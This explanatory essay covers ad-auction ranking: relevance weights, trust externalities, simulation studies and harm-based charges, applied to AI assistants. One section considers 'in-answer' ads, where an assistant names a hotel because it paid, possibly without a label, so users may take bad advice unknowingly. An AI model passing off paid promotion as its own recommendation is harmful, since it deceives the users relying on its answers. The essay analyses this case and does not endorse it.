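# Irrelevant ads, user trust and relevance-weighted ad ranking in AI assistant answers

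## How ad auctions rank ads, and how one bad ad can harm the rest

Search engines sell ads that appear beside their results, and some companies now sell ads in AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer questions in prose instead of returning a list of links. In both cases, the company has to choose which ads to show. The highest bidder's ad may be one that hardly any users want, and people who keep seeing useless ads may stop looking at all ads, including good ones. In *The Pollution Effect*, first presented at a workshop in 2009, Linden, Meek and Chickering (2011) gave this loss its name and concluded that search engines should give more weight to relevance, and less to money, when they rank ads. Their argument concerned search pages, where users can see which links are ads. Whether it applies to AI assistants depends largely on whether users can also recognize the ads there.

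### Keyword auctions

A search engine runs a keyword auction for each search query. Advertisers choose search terms in advance and state the most they will pay for a click. A travel agent might bid on "Hawaii". When someone searches for that word, the search engine compares the bids, picks a few ads and places them in order on the results page. An advertiser pays only if the user clicks. Advertisers compete for the top of the page because users look there more, so the same ad gets more clicks higher up.

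An ad's click-through rate (CTR) is the share of its showings that lead to a click. Lahaie and Pennock (2007), in *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions*, split it into the chance that a user notices the ad, which depends on its position, and the chance that a user who has noticed it clicks on it, which depends on the ad itself. This lets a search engine compare two ads fairly even if one has always run at the bottom of the page. Ranking formulas use CTRs corrected for position in this way.

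*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces keyword auctions to 1997, when GoTo (later Overture) began selling clicks by keyword and charging each advertiser its own bid. The paper shows why this rule made bids unstable with an example in which three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, compete for two positions that draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to stay above it, the $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, and the bids never settle. Google ended this cycle in its own system in February 2002 with a second-price rule, under which each winner pays the lowest price that keeps its position. If the three advertisers now bid their full values, the top one pays $4 a click, the next pays $2, and none of them gains by changing its bid.

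Under this rule, an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding less than its full value. If the lower position drew 180 clicks an hour instead of 100, the $10 advertiser would make $1,440 an hour there, at $8 of profit per click, compared with $1,200 at the top. Economists who model these auctions therefore cannot assume that an advertiser's bid equals its true value. Lahaie and Pennock, and later Linden and colleagues, assume that bids settle at a point where no advertiser would prefer another position at the price it would pay there.

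### The relevance weight

Yahoo used to rank ads by bid alone. Google multiplied each bid by the ad's expected CTR, because a search engine is selling space on a page, and a high bid per click earns nothing from that space if nobody clicks. Lahaie and Pennock put both rules into one formula:

score = bid × CTR^alpha

The exponent alpha is the relevance weight. When alpha is 0, CTR has no effect and the highest bid wins. When alpha is 1, the score equals the money the search engine would collect per showing, on average, if advertisers paid their full bids. Higher values of alpha favour ads that users click more often. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays a price per click equal to the next ad's bid multiplied by (next ad's CTR ÷ winner's CTR)^alpha.

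Suppose advertisers A and B compete for a single position. A bids $4 a click for an ad with a CTR of 2%, and B bids $2 a click for an ad with a CTR of 5%. At a weight of 1, their scores are 0.08 and 0.10, so B wins and pays $4 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or $1.60 a click. The table shows the same calculation for three weights.

| Relevance weight | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per 1,000 showings | Bid A needs to beat B |
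|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $2.00 | $40 | over $2.00 |
| 1 | B | $1.60 | $80 | over $5.00 |
| 2 | B | $0.64 | $32 | over $12.50 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 leaves B in the position but cuts B's price by more than half, which reduces the search engine's revenue by $48 per thousand showings. It also sharply raises the bid A would need to take the position. With these two bids, revenue is highest at a weight of about 0.76, where B only just outranks A and pays nearly its full $2 bid. The same mechanism explains one of Lahaie and Pennock's main findings, that a weight well below 1 can bring in the most revenue, especially when the advertisers who value clicks most also have the highest CTRs.

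They also proved that the expected number of clicks never falls as the weight rises, but that the total value of those clicks to advertisers and the search engine together peaks at a weight of 1. Suppose a click were worth $12 to A, and A bid that much. A's ad would then be worth 24 cents per showing and B's 10 cents, yet B would still win at a weight of 2, for a loss of 14 cents in that auction. A weight of 2 makes sense here only if showing A's ad instead of B's would do at least 14 cents of harm to users, or to the platform and its advertisers in later auctions.

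Google's present system scores each ad on its bid, its quality, the quality of the page it leads to, the context of the search and several other factors, according to *About Ad Rank*, a Google help page for advertisers. An ad must reach a minimum score to appear. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives the example of five ads with scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, where a place above the search results requires 40 and a place below them requires 8. Two ads appear above the results, two appear below, and the ad with a score of 5 does not appear. Each advertiser pays just enough to beat the next eligible score or the minimum. A relevance threshold is a minimum relevance below which the platform shows no ad, whatever the bid. Google's minimum score is not quite that, because the bid counts towards the score, but Google does take ad quality into account when it sets the minimum.

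### Harm on one page and harm over time

An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) uses the standard example of pollution. A polluter considers its own costs and profits but ignores the health costs and lost tourism that fall on others, so it produces too much.

Ads on the same page can reduce one another's value because they compete for users' limited attention. In Hummel and McAfee's *Position Auctions with Externalities and Brand Effects* (2014), a better ad draws clicks away from its neighbours. Aggarwal, Wang and Zhao's *Online Advertising with Spatial Interactions* (2026) instead models crowding, where an ad loses more of its value the closer other ads are to it, regardless of who placed them. Both models cover only effects within a single page.

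Linden and colleagues argue that a user who sees irrelevant ads comes to expect more of them and looks at ads less often on later visits. They assume that this user either looks at the advertising section or ignores all of it, so the loss reaches every ad in the section. In effect, they add a step before noticing and clicking, which is whether the user looks at ads at all. If the share of users who do so fell from 50% to 49%, every advertiser on the service would lose 2% of its clicks, including those that had never bid on the irrelevant ad's keyword. A service's ad attention is how readily its users look at and consider ads. A trust externality is the lasting loss that one poor ad causes to other advertisers, the platform and users, and that its advertiser does not pay for.

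The harm an ad does to other ads on a single page and the harm it does over many visits call for opposite corrections to the ranking. On a single page, the ads that users most want to click take the most from their neighbours, so the ranking rule that Hummel and McAfee derive deducts an amount from each ad's score in proportion to how clickable the ad is. This helps less clickable ads, like A's, against more clickable ones, like B's. Over many visits, the damage comes from ads that few people want, so the ranking has to penalize those ads instead.

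Pay-per-click pricing makes the lasting harm easy to overlook. At a weight of 0, A pays for 20 clicks in every thousand showings. It pays nothing for the other 980, including every showing in which a user looked at the ad and found nothing of interest.

Whether this harm exists, and how large it is, are empirical questions. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, called it "natural to suppose" that good experiences after clicking on ads make users more willing to click in future and that bad experiences make them less willing. Linden and colleagues also assumed the effect in their simulation rather than measuring it. More recently, according to PPC Land's *Google Research shows ad auction model shift from CPC to user lifetime*, researchers at Yale and Google built a model in which users' CTRs change with the quality of the ads they saw in earlier rounds. Varian had in mind users who click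 and are disappointed, whereas Linden and colleagues had in mind users who see an ad and do not click. This difference matters because ranking by CTR penalises ads that nobody clicks but does much less about ads that attract clicks and then disappoint.

### Three meanings of relevance

People who write about ads use "relevance" to mean at least three things: how likely a user is to click an ad, how well the ad fits the topic of the query, and how much it benefits the user. An ad for a very expensive loan can fit a search about paying off debts, attract many clicks from worried people, and leave those who take the loan worse off.

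Google's *5 ways to use Quality Score to improve your performance* explains that the company's diagnostic for advertisers separately rates an ad's expected clickthrough rate, how well it matches the intent behind the search, and how relevant and useful the advertiser's page is to people who click. The guide also warns that a luxury shoe seller who offers a free bow tie may get more clicks but fewer loyal customers.

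*The Role of Relevance in Sponsored Search* (Aiello, Arapakis and colleagues, 2016) compared the CTRs of about 28,000 query-ad pairs with the judgements of trained editors. Ads that matched the query perfectly had the highest CTRs, and irrelevant ads had some of the lowest. Between these extremes, the two measures agreed less well. Of the ads that the editors rated "Highly Relevant", 60% had received no clicks, and the editors judged 17% of the ads with a CTR between 1% and 10% to be irrelevant.

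The 60% figure is probably due in part to sparse data. In a larger sample of the search engine's traffic, Aiello and colleagues found that more than 70% of such pairs had fewer than ten showings, and an ad with a true CTR of 5% has a 60% chance of getting no clicks in ten showings. The 17% figure is harder to explain by a single stray click on a rarely shown ad, because an ad needs at least ten showings to have a nonzero recorded CTR of 10% or less. Neither figure measures benefit to the user, which is harder to observe than clicks or topic.

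Relevance-weighted ranking places each ad by its estimated relevance as well as its bid, so it can favour quite different ads depending on which kind of relevance the platform estimates.

### Ads beside the answer and ads inside it

On the search pages that Edelman and colleagues described, users could clearly tell the ads from the search results, so a user who lost patience with the ads could skip them and keep using the results. Linden and colleagues' model depends on this, since it assumes that users can ignore the advertising section as a whole.

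An AI assistant can keep the same boundary. A separate ad is a labelled ad outside the assistant's answer, like the ads OpenAI places below answers in ChatGPT. Users can learn to skip it without changing their opinion of the answer. An in-answer ad is paid promotion inside the assistant's own recommendations or wording, with or without a label. If someone asks for a good hotel in Lisbon and the assistant names one because the hotel paid, the user has no separate ad to skip.

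A poor ad can reduce users' attention to ads and their trust in the assistant, meaning how far they rely on its answers, with or without ads. A poor ad shown separately from the answer may reduce only ad attention. A poor ad within the answer may do more harm if the user recognises it, because they may then doubt the rest of that answer and other answers too. If the user does not recognise it, the platform may observe no loss of attention or trust, even though the user has taken bad advice.

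### Four premises

Applied to an assistant, the argument for ranking ads by relevance needs all of the following to be true.

1. Users notice irrelevant ads. They have to recognise that something is an ad, and also that it is of no use to them.
2. Users respond by discounting later ads. They could instead shrug, hold it against that one advertiser, or leave the service.
3. The loss lasts and falls on others.
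4. The measure that the platform ranks by tracks what benefits users.

The loss has to fall on other advertisers, because ordinary ranking already deals with an ad that harms only its own advertiser. If users ignored later ads from that advertiser and no one else's, its CTR would fall, and a weight of 1 would push its ads down the page. The loss also has to last, because a dip in ad attention that wore off within minutes would be unlikely to add up to the 14 cents per showing in the example above.

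Linden and colleagues took a click as a sign that the user had found the ad useful. They acknowledged that this doesn't hold for deceptive ads, but assumed that the search engine already discards suspect clicks, such as those of users who leave the advertiser's site at once. If the filter misses a misleading ad that attracts many clicks, a higher relevance weight makes that ad more likely to win. For example, a misleading ad with a CTR of 10% and a bid of 60 cents would lose to B's ad at a weight of 1 but win at a weight of 2, and its advertiser would then pay 50 cents a click.

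## The 2009 simulation that favoured relevant ads

Linden and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge a 2007 study by Lahaie and Pennock, who had simulated auctions for one popular Yahoo keyword and found that the search engine would earn the most by ranking ads on bids alone. Linden and colleagues repeated the simulation with one added assumption, that users click less on every ad when the ranking favours ads few people want. Ranking by bid alone then lost its advantage. However, they chose how much clicks would fall, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

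### The case for ranking by bid

Lahaie and Pennock studied a keyword that drew over a million searches a month. From Yahoo's records, they estimated how clickable each ad was and inferred from the bids what a click was worth to each advertiser. They fitted a probability distribution to each set of estimates, drew simulated advertisers from these distributions, 13 at a time, and had them compete for 12 positions at different relevance weights. Advertisers who valued clicks more tended to have more clickable ads, with a rank correlation of about 0.4.

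A weight of 0 brought in 25% more revenue than a weight of 1, but it cut the number of clicks by 17% and the total value of those clicks to advertisers and the search engine by 9%. A search engine willing to lose at most 5% of both clicks and value could use a weight of 0.6 and earn 11% more than at 1. Lahaie and Pennock warned that dissatisfied users and advertisers might leave, which would reduce future revenue, but their simulation did not include this effect.

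The 25% gain depends on this correlation. Because of it, mostly the same ads win at either weight, and a lower weight mainly makes their advertisers pay more. With no correlation, revenue was about the same at weights of 0 and 1, and with a negative correlation it was higher at a weight of 1.

Later work on more markets supports a milder version of the result. *Nonparametric estimation of sponsored search auctions and impact of Ad quality* (Kim and Pal, 2024) used four months of Yahoo data from 2008 on ads for cruises, car insurance, laptops, cable TV and collectible coins. Choosing the best weight between 0 and 1 for each category raised simulated revenue by 8.5% to 24.3%. For cruises, the best weight was 0.6 rather than 0. A revenue gain of up to 24.3% came with falls of 28.3% in advertisers' profits and 30.2% in consumer welfare, measured by how clickable the winning ads were. The model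 also leaves out lasting effects on users, and Kim and Pal add that a search engine concerned with its long-term relationships should use a higher weight than the one that maximises revenue.

A search engine can also raise revenue without lowering its relevance weight. *Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2013) analysed a case with one ad position and two advertisers, one of whose ads was twice as likely to be clicked. Lowering the weight to the value that earned the most raised revenue by 23%, while setting the same minimum price per click for both advertisers raised it by 52%. The uniform minimum price also raised more revenue in larger simulated auctions. This weakens the case for ranking by bid, even before counting lost attention.

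### How lost attention enters the model

Lahaie and Pennock assumed that each ad's click-through rate would be the same at any relevance weight. Linden and colleagues thought this implausible, because a search engine that ranked by bid would keep putting unwanted ads at the top of the page.

They simulated 9.6 million auctions with the same 12 positions, 13 advertisers, fitted distributions and correlation of 0.4. They varied the weight from -2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Negative weights favour ads that users are less likely to click, so no search engine would use them, but the earlier study had included them.

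In Linden and colleagues' first set of simulations, which had no trust externality, revenue again peaked at a weight of 0. They describe total value as essentially flat between weights of 0 and 2, whereas Lahaie and Pennock had measured a 9% difference between 0 and 1.

For the second set, Linden and colleagues made the distribution of CTRs depend on the weight. They used a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, and its mean is:

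mean CTR = first parameter ÷ (first parameter + second parameter)

The first parameter stays at 2.71. The second is 46.43 at a weight of -2, 25.43 at a weight of 1 (the value fitted to Yahoo's data) and 18.43 at a weight of 2. Across these three weights, it falls by 7 for each unit increase in weight, which implies 32.43 at a weight of 0.

| Relevance weight | Second parameter | Mean CTR | Difference from a weight of 1 |
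|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 46.43 | 5.5% | -43% |
| 0 | 32.43 | 7.7% | -20% |
| 1 | 25.43 | 9.6% | none |
| 2 | 18.43 | 12.8% | +33% |

Linden and colleagues assume that if a search engine stopped considering relevance and ranked ads by bid alone, the average ad would lose a fifth of its clicks, even in the same position on the page.

This change has almost the same effect as multiplying every ad's CTR by the same number. If every CTR falls by 20%, the ranking and the price per click stay the same, because they depend on how the ads' CTRs compare with one another. The ads get 20% fewer clicks, so revenue falls by 20%.

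### What the simulation found

With the trust externality included, revenue was nearly flat for weights between 0.3 and 2.0 and highest at 1.5 and above, instead of peaking at a weight of 0. Clicks and total value rose almost in a straight line up to a weight of 2. Linden and colleagues concluded that search engines using a weight of 1 could raise it at no long-term cost to themselves, and that users and advertisers would benefit.

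Most of this follows from multiplying the two studies' numbers. Lahaie and Pennock found that a weight of 0 earns 25% more than a weight of 1. If it also reduces every ad's clicks by 20%, revenue is 1.25 × 0.80, or 1.00 times the revenue at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.6, an 11% gain combined with an assumed 9% loss of clicks leaves revenue about 1% higher. The assumed loss of clicks happens to cancel the advantage of ranking by bid almost exactly.

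The assumption is also why total value keeps rising at weights above 1. Without it, total value would peak at 1. In the second set of simulations, total value kept rising because the average ad got a third more clicks at a weight of 2.

Linden and colleagues tested how much the size of the effect matters by making it 20% weaker and 20% stronger. The middle column below shows each version in lost clicks, assuming the 20% applies to the step of 7 in the second parameter.

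| Assumed trust externality | Clicks an average ad loses when the weight drops from 1 to 0 | Weights with the highest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 20% weaker | 17% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Main version | 20% | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| 20% stronger | 23% | 1 to 2 |

The weight that maximizes a search engine's revenue is below 1 if ranking by bid reduces clicks by 17%, and at least 1 if it reduces them by 23%. Linden and colleagues call this sensitivity "modest" and conclude that reasonable versions of the model support a weight of at least 1. But in their weaker version, revenue peaks at a weight of 0.4, and they had no data to show that this version was less realistic than the other two.

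### An effect of unknown size

Linden (2009) was more cautious in *Ad fatigue and relevance*, a blog post from the day after the workshop. He wrote that the simulation had shown only that ad fatigue might be important, and that someone still had to measure the size of the effect. This is a fair description of what the simulation can support.

The paper calls the assumed effect modest and conservative, but it looks large compared with its supposed cause. With 13 advertisers and 12 positions, the search engine leaves out only one ad at any weight, so a lower weight mostly moves ads up or down the page. That reordering accounts for the 17% fall in clicks that Lahaie and Pennock found. The model then assumes that this somewhat worse page makes users lose interest and permanently click 20% fewer of the ads they would otherwise have clicked on every search, which brings the total fall to about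 a third. That could be true, but it needs evidence. On a service with room for only one ad, a change of weight would replace the ad instead of moving it down the page, so the simulation is a poor guide to how users would react there.

Kim and Pal's results show roughly how large the effect would have to be in other markets. A revenue gain of 8.5% disappears if all ads lose about 8% of their clicks, and a gain of 24.3% if they lose about 20%. In some markets, then, a much smaller effect than the one Linden and colleagues assumed would make lowering the weight a mistake.

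It is also somewhat unclear where their scale should start. They treat the Yahoo data as if it came from auctions with a weight of 1. Lahaie and Pennock did not say which ranking rule was in use when they collected the data, but they wrote that Yahoo had ranked by bid alone "until recently". If the data came from that older system, the fitted CTRs belong at a weight of 0. With the same step of 7, ads would then lose 25% of their clicks under ranking by bid, instead of 20%. That change is larger than the difference between the main and stronger versions.

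The model compares long-run outcomes but doesn't describe how a service moves from one to another. If a search engine raised its weight from 1 to 2, prices would fall at once, while attention would recover at an unknown speed. In the main version, revenue is about the same at both weights even though ads get a third more clicks at 2, so the search engine would at first earn roughly a quarter less. If attention rose evenly over two years, the search engine would lose about a quarter of one year's revenue in total, and its revenue would then be back where it started. Lowering the weight would raise revenue immediately, but revenue would decline later, which could tempt a manager who has to meet this year's target.

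Users in the model also react to the weight itself rather than to the ads they have seen, so lowering the weight would reduce clicks even if every advertiser had an excellent ad. Linden and colleagues considered tracking the damage from each showing of each ad, but decided that this would need too many new parameters. Varian had already described a fuller model in *The Economics of Internet Search*, a lecture published in 2006. In that model, showing an ad brings in a known amount today and may make the user more or less likely to click in future, so the search engine should consider both when choosing ads. Such a model could include decline and recovery, but someone would first have to measure how strongly users react and for how long.

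### More clicks do not always mean more benefit

Linden and colleagues report that users gain from higher weights, but they measure this gain by the number of clicks. If search engines fail to filter out some deceptive ads, a higher weight helps those ads win and gives advertisers a stronger reason to create them.

At a weight of 2, doubling an ad's CTR raises its score as much as quadrupling its bid, and also lowers the advertiser's total bill. In the earlier example, advertiser B has a CTR of 5% and pays $32 per thousand showings at a weight of 2. If B doubled its CTR to 10% with a misleading headline, the price per click would fall from 64 cents to 16 cents, and B would pay $16 for twice as many clicks. At a weight of 1, B would pay $80 with either headline. Pay-per-click pricing normally discourages advertisers from attracting people who will never buy, because each wasted click costs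 money, but at a weight of 1 the extra clicks add nothing to B's bill, and at higher weights they reduce it.

A high weight also magnifies errors in estimating CTR. The simulation has no such errors because it assumes the search engine knows each ad's CTR exactly. If the search engine underestimates an ad's CTR by 20%, the ad's score is 20% too low at a weight of 1 and 36% too low at a weight of 2. This is most likely to hurt new ads, which have little click history. Thompson and Leyton-Brown cite later work in which Lahaie and McAfee found that lowering the weight can increase total value when CTR estimates are noisy. That is a reason to use a lower weight even when short-term revenue is not a goal.

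### What search engines were doing

In support of their model, Linden and colleagues pointed out that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had all settled on a weight of 1. The researchers suggested that the companies might have discovered through experiments that relevance is profitable in the long run.

This was wrong about Yahoo. In The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010), Yahoo's chief economist, Preston McAfee, said the company had been using a weight between 0 and 1 since 2007, a practice called squashing. He said advertisers with very clickable ads are hard to beat, and handicapping them makes everyone bid higher. He would not say how far Yahoo had lowered the weight. Google pointed The Register to materials suggesting that it did not squash, but did not answer the question directly.

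Google's choice of a weight of 1 also has a simpler explanation. According to Varian, Google wanted to put the ads with the highest expected revenue in the best positions. A company could choose that rule by considering only the current results page. The main version of the simulation predicts almost the same revenue at weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, so it gives no particular reason to expect search engines to choose 1.

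There is better evidence that search engines worried about driving users away. Varian wrote that a bad ad could be especially harmful in a prominent position, and that Google required ads at the top of the page to meet extra quality criteria. Yahoo's chief technology officer, Raymie Stata, told reporters that the company had to balance squashing against keeping ads relevant. Both companies apparently believed that poor ads did harm, but neither statement includes an estimate of how much.

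### Who bears the loss

Suppose a service sells a million clicks a day at an average price of $1.50, and each click is worth $2.50 to the advertiser who buys it. One careless advertiser buys 100 of these clicks. Its ads discourage so many people from looking at ads that every advertiser loses 2% of its clicks. The service now sells 20,000 fewer clicks and loses $30,000 a day. Advertisers lose $20,000 a day in profit, including $2 lost by the careless advertiser. Users also miss some ads that would have helped them.

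The careless advertiser has almost no reason to improve its ads, but the service has a strong one, because it owns every ad position and loses a sale whenever one ad drives users away from another.

*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) examines advertising when nobody owns the positions. Its main example is junk mail. Anyone who pays the postage can send a letter, and recipients decide how many to open based on how good the letters usually are. If a letter costs 10 cents to send and people open half of them, a letter is profitable if it earns more than 20 cents when opened. No sender considers that another dull letter makes people less likely to read the rest, so the senders together overuse the recipient's attention as a common resource. An owner of the mailbox would limit the number of letters to keep people reading.

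Higher postage can also help in this model. It drives out the senders who earn least, and people open more of the remaining letters if those are better on average. This works only if the letters that earn senders the most also tend to be the ones recipients value. Bids for ads have the same weakness, because an advertiser may pay a lot for clicks on an ad that hardly anyone wants. The relevance weight addresses this by favouring ads that users are more likely to click, but it still relies on clicks to measure what users value.

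A service that owns all its ad positions still bears only part of the loss. In the example, it loses $30,000 of the $50,000 lost each day, and advertisers lose the other $20,000. Suppose raising its relevance weight would prevent the whole loss but also lower ad prices, costing the service $40,000 a day. Advertisers would be $60,000 a day better off and the service $10,000 a day worse off, so it would probably not raise the weight.

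In the simulation, too, total value rises between weights of 1 and 2 while revenue stays about the same, so advertisers receive nearly all the financial gain. The search engine has enough reason not to rank by bid alone, but little reason to raise the weight above 1. Linden and colleagues answer that a search engine with nothing to lose might as well choose the weight that is best for everyone else. This argument would be more persuasive if the change cost nothing in the meantime. A search engine might still gain if satisfied advertisers spent more or new ones joined, but the simulation fixes the number of advertisers at 13 per auction, so it can't show the effect of new ones joining.

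The incentive is weaker still for a service that shares its users with others. *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* (Anderson and Peitz, 2020) models viewers who divide their time among several media platforms and can take in only a fixed number of ads. Each extra ad makes all the others less likely to register, including those on other platforms. A large platform shows fewer ads because much of this harm falls on its own advertisers, whereas most of the harm from a small platform's ads falls on its rivals. A monopoly would never show more ads than viewers could take in. As informal support, Anderson and Peitz cite an industry report that American television groups with small audiences carried more advertising.

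Their model deals with too many ads rather than irrelevant ones, and with limited memory rather than lost trust, so it applies here only by analogy. The closest parallel is a user who sees poor ads on one search engine and starts ignoring ads on all of them. A small search engine would then bear little of the harm it caused. Linden and colleagues assume that the loss stays with the search engine responsible, which gives that company the strongest reason to prevent it. A 2005 survey cited by Varian found that 56% of users used several search engines. Such users could carry their distrust of ads from one search engine to another, but they could also easily abandon the one with the worst ads, which would then lose all the revenue from them.

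## Charging each ad for the harm it does

A relevance weight deals with harm only indirectly, through clicks. A platform could instead estimate the future revenue it would lose by showing an ad and subtract that from the ad's score. Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed this in *Ad Auction Design and User Experience* (2007), two years before Linden and colleagues presented their simulation. Their proposal applies the standard remedy for pollution, making the polluter pay for the damage.

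### The score and the price

For a single ad position, the rule is:

score = bid × CTR − expected harm per showing

The first part is the ad's expected payment at its full bid, which is also its score at a relevance weight of 1. The winner pays enough to match the next ad's score and to cover its own harm:

price per click = (next ad's score + winner's expected harm per showing) ÷ winner's CTR

Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) report in *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* that Abrams and Schwarz proved this auction has an equilibrium that maximizes total value minus harm.

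Abrams and Schwarz's rule charges for harm that follows a click, such as a visit to a useless page. *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types* (Bax, 2019) extends the rule to harm from just seeing an ad, the kind that concerned Linden and colleagues. Under pay-per-click pricing, the platform can collect this charge only when a user clicks. If an ad does 1 cent of harm per showing and 2% of users click it, the charge adds 50 cents to the price of each click.

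### An ad that many users click and regret

Advertisers A and B from the earlier examples now compete with C, the misleading ad that bids 60 cents and has a CTR of 10%. Suppose that each disappointing click costs the platform 50 cents in later revenue, and that seeing an ad does no harm. Clicks on A and B disappoint 20% of the time, compared with 90% for C. The table shows the results per thousand showings.

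| Ad | Clicks | Payment at full bid | Disappointing clicks | Harm | Payment minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $80 | 4 | $2 | $78 |
| B | 50 | $100 | 10 | $5 | $95 |
| C | 100 | $60 | 90 | $45 | $15 |

At a relevance weight of 2, C wins and pays $50. The platform later loses $45, so it keeps $5. Under the harm charge, B wins and pays $83, or $1.66 a click, and the platform keeps $78 after subtracting the harm.

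A weight of 1 also selects B, but C could then overtake B by bidding more than $1.00. Under the harm charge, C would have to bid more than $1.40.

The charge also removes the reward for misleading headlines. Suppose B again doubles its clicks with a misleading headline, and none of the 50 extra visitors buy anything. The ad is still worth $100 to B, but its harm rises from $5 to $30. To beat A, B would have to pay $108, more than the $100 the position is worth to it. At a weight of 1, the same headline would not have cost B anything.

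Some evidence suggests that popular ads can be unpleasant. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, cite a study of Yahoo's mobile news stream in which the quarter of ads with the highest click-through rates included the largest share of highly offensive ads.

### Estimating the charge

The rule works well only if the estimate of harm is accurate. Later work uses the term "shadow cost" for the long-run revenue that a platform loses by showing an ad. *Optimally Integrating Ad Auction into E-Commerce Platforms* (2020) explains that in Li, Liu and Liu (2013), *Optimal keyword auctions for optimal user experiences*, this cost depends on both the advertiser and the ad's position. A bad ad can therefore cost the platform more at the top of the page than at the bottom.

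These auctions take the cost as given. *User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) derives it from users' behaviour. Its model is the Yale and Google one, in which users' CTRs change with the ads they have seen. The auction that earns the most in the long run adds a correction to each ad's score for the ad's effect on later revenue. The correction can be positive, so the platform may show a very good ad that brings in little money now.

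Suppose a user would bring in $10 of ad revenue over the coming years. An ad that permanently makes this user 0.1% less willing to click does 1 cent of harm, or $10 per thousand showings. If the effect were 1%, the harm would be $100 per thousand, and B's ad would no longer be worth showing. Cai and colleagues assume that the platform knows these effects or can learn them from data.

Even a perfect estimate of the platform's loss would leave out part of the harm. In the earlier example of a careless advertiser, a charge based only on the service's revenue would cover 60% of the financial loss and none of the loss to users. A platform that also sells subscriptions may want to charge advertisers even less. In Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim's *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), annoying ads on a cheap plan let the platform charge more for its better plans.

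### How advertisers respond

Advertisers can gain from a harm charge. In an example from Stourm and Bax, ten simulated advertisers compete for one position. Without a charge, the winner values the position at 6.04 and pays 5.57, and its annoying ad later costs the publisher 2.20. With a charge, a different advertiser wins. It values the position at only 4.50, but its ad slightly improves the user's experience. The publisher's net revenue rises from 3.37 to 3.84, and the winner's profit rises from 0.47 to 0.75. But advertisers gain only if enough of them compete, and they need more competition if the most annoying ads are also the most effective.

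Automated bidding is a more serious problem for the charge. Deng and colleagues study software that buys as much value as it can while meeting a target return across all its purchases. In an example based on theirs, an advertiser faces no competitors and can buy two ad positions. The first is worth 10 cents to the advertiser and does 90 cents of harm, and the second is worth $11 and does $10 of harm. An advertiser that maximised profit would buy only the second. Software that only has to break even buys both, because their combined value of $11.10 covers the $10.90 in harm charges. Total value after harm is then 20 cents, compared with $1.00 if it had bought only the second.

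Deng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this behaviour can destroy almost all the value the auction could have created. Scaling the charges separately for each auction guarantees at least half of the maximum value, and scaling them for each bidder guarantees at least a quarter. Either method requires the platform to know much more than the harm each ad does.

### Leaving a position empty

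If an ad's expected harm exceeds its expected payment, its score is negative and the platform should not show it. Suppose C is the only bidder and offers 30 cents a click. It would pay at most $30 per thousand showings and do $45 of harm, so the position should stay empty. No relevance weight can produce this result, because under relevance weighting any ad with a positive bid and a positive CTR has a positive score. Changing the weight only changes the order of the ads.

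*Incorporating User Utility Into Sponsored-Search Auctions* (Engel and Chickering, 2008) describes a ranking rule that can choose to show no ad. (Chickering also co-wrote the 2009 simulation.) The rule counts what users gain or lose from each ad, at a dollar value set by the platform. In one version, a user gains 0.6 from clicking an ad that leads to a relevant page, loses 0.4 from clicking one that does not, and loses 0.05 from looking at an ad without clicking. One good click therefore makes up for 12 looks without a click, so an ad clicked by fewer than one in 13 people who look at it makes users worse off on average, even if every click leads to a relevant page. The platform shows such an ad only if the payment exceeds the dollar value it puts on the users' loss.

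Engel and Chickering tested the rule on 2,557 real bids for 470 queries on Microsoft's Live Search, with room for up to six ads per query. Versions that counted harm to users balanced revenue and relevance better than a version that counted only the benefits, because they left out some weak ads. As the value the platform placed on user satisfaction rose from zero to 30 or 40 cents per search, relevance improved substantially and revenue fell slightly. However, the relevance measure deducted points for ads that were probably irrelevant, so leaving them out was bound to improve the score. Engel and Chickering also chose the values for harm to users instead of measuring them.

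A relevance threshold also lets a relevance-weighted auction show no ad, but it works only if it measures the right kind of relevance. A minimum CTR of 3% would exclude A and admit C, whereas requiring that at least half of an ad's clicks satisfy users would exclude only C.

Unlike a harm charge, a threshold applies however much the advertiser is willing to pay, so it better suits harm that a platform can recognise but cannot price, including harm to users that never reduces the platform's revenue. It is also cruder, because an ad just below the threshold is never shown, even if it is very valuable, and an advertiser whose ad is just above the threshold has no reason to improve it. Stourm and Bax similarly expect bans on annoying ads to push ads towards the limit of what the platform allows.

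### Users who judge ads by experience

*Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (Athey and Ellison, 2011) explains why irrelevant ads might reduce clicks on good ones. In its model, each user has a need, and each ad has some chance of meeting it. Users don't know this chance before clicking, but they know how good the search engine's ads usually are. Clicking takes effort, so they work down the list until they find what they need or the next ad doesn't seem worth clicking.

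In their 2009 working paper of the same title, Athey and Ellison add the possibility that every ad on a page is useless. Suppose four advertisers compete, and users know that 10% of pages have only useless ads. By the paper's formula, users' estimate of the chance that the first ad will help falls from 80% to 72%. If the first ad fails, their estimate for the second is 32% instead of 50%, and if that fails too, their estimate for the third is 14% instead of 29%. Good ads lose clicks because users cannot tell in advance which pages have only useless ads.

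This is a trust externality that depends only on users' sensible guesses, not on irritation or habit. The model does not show how users learn that 10% of pages are useless, or how quickly they would notice an improvement.

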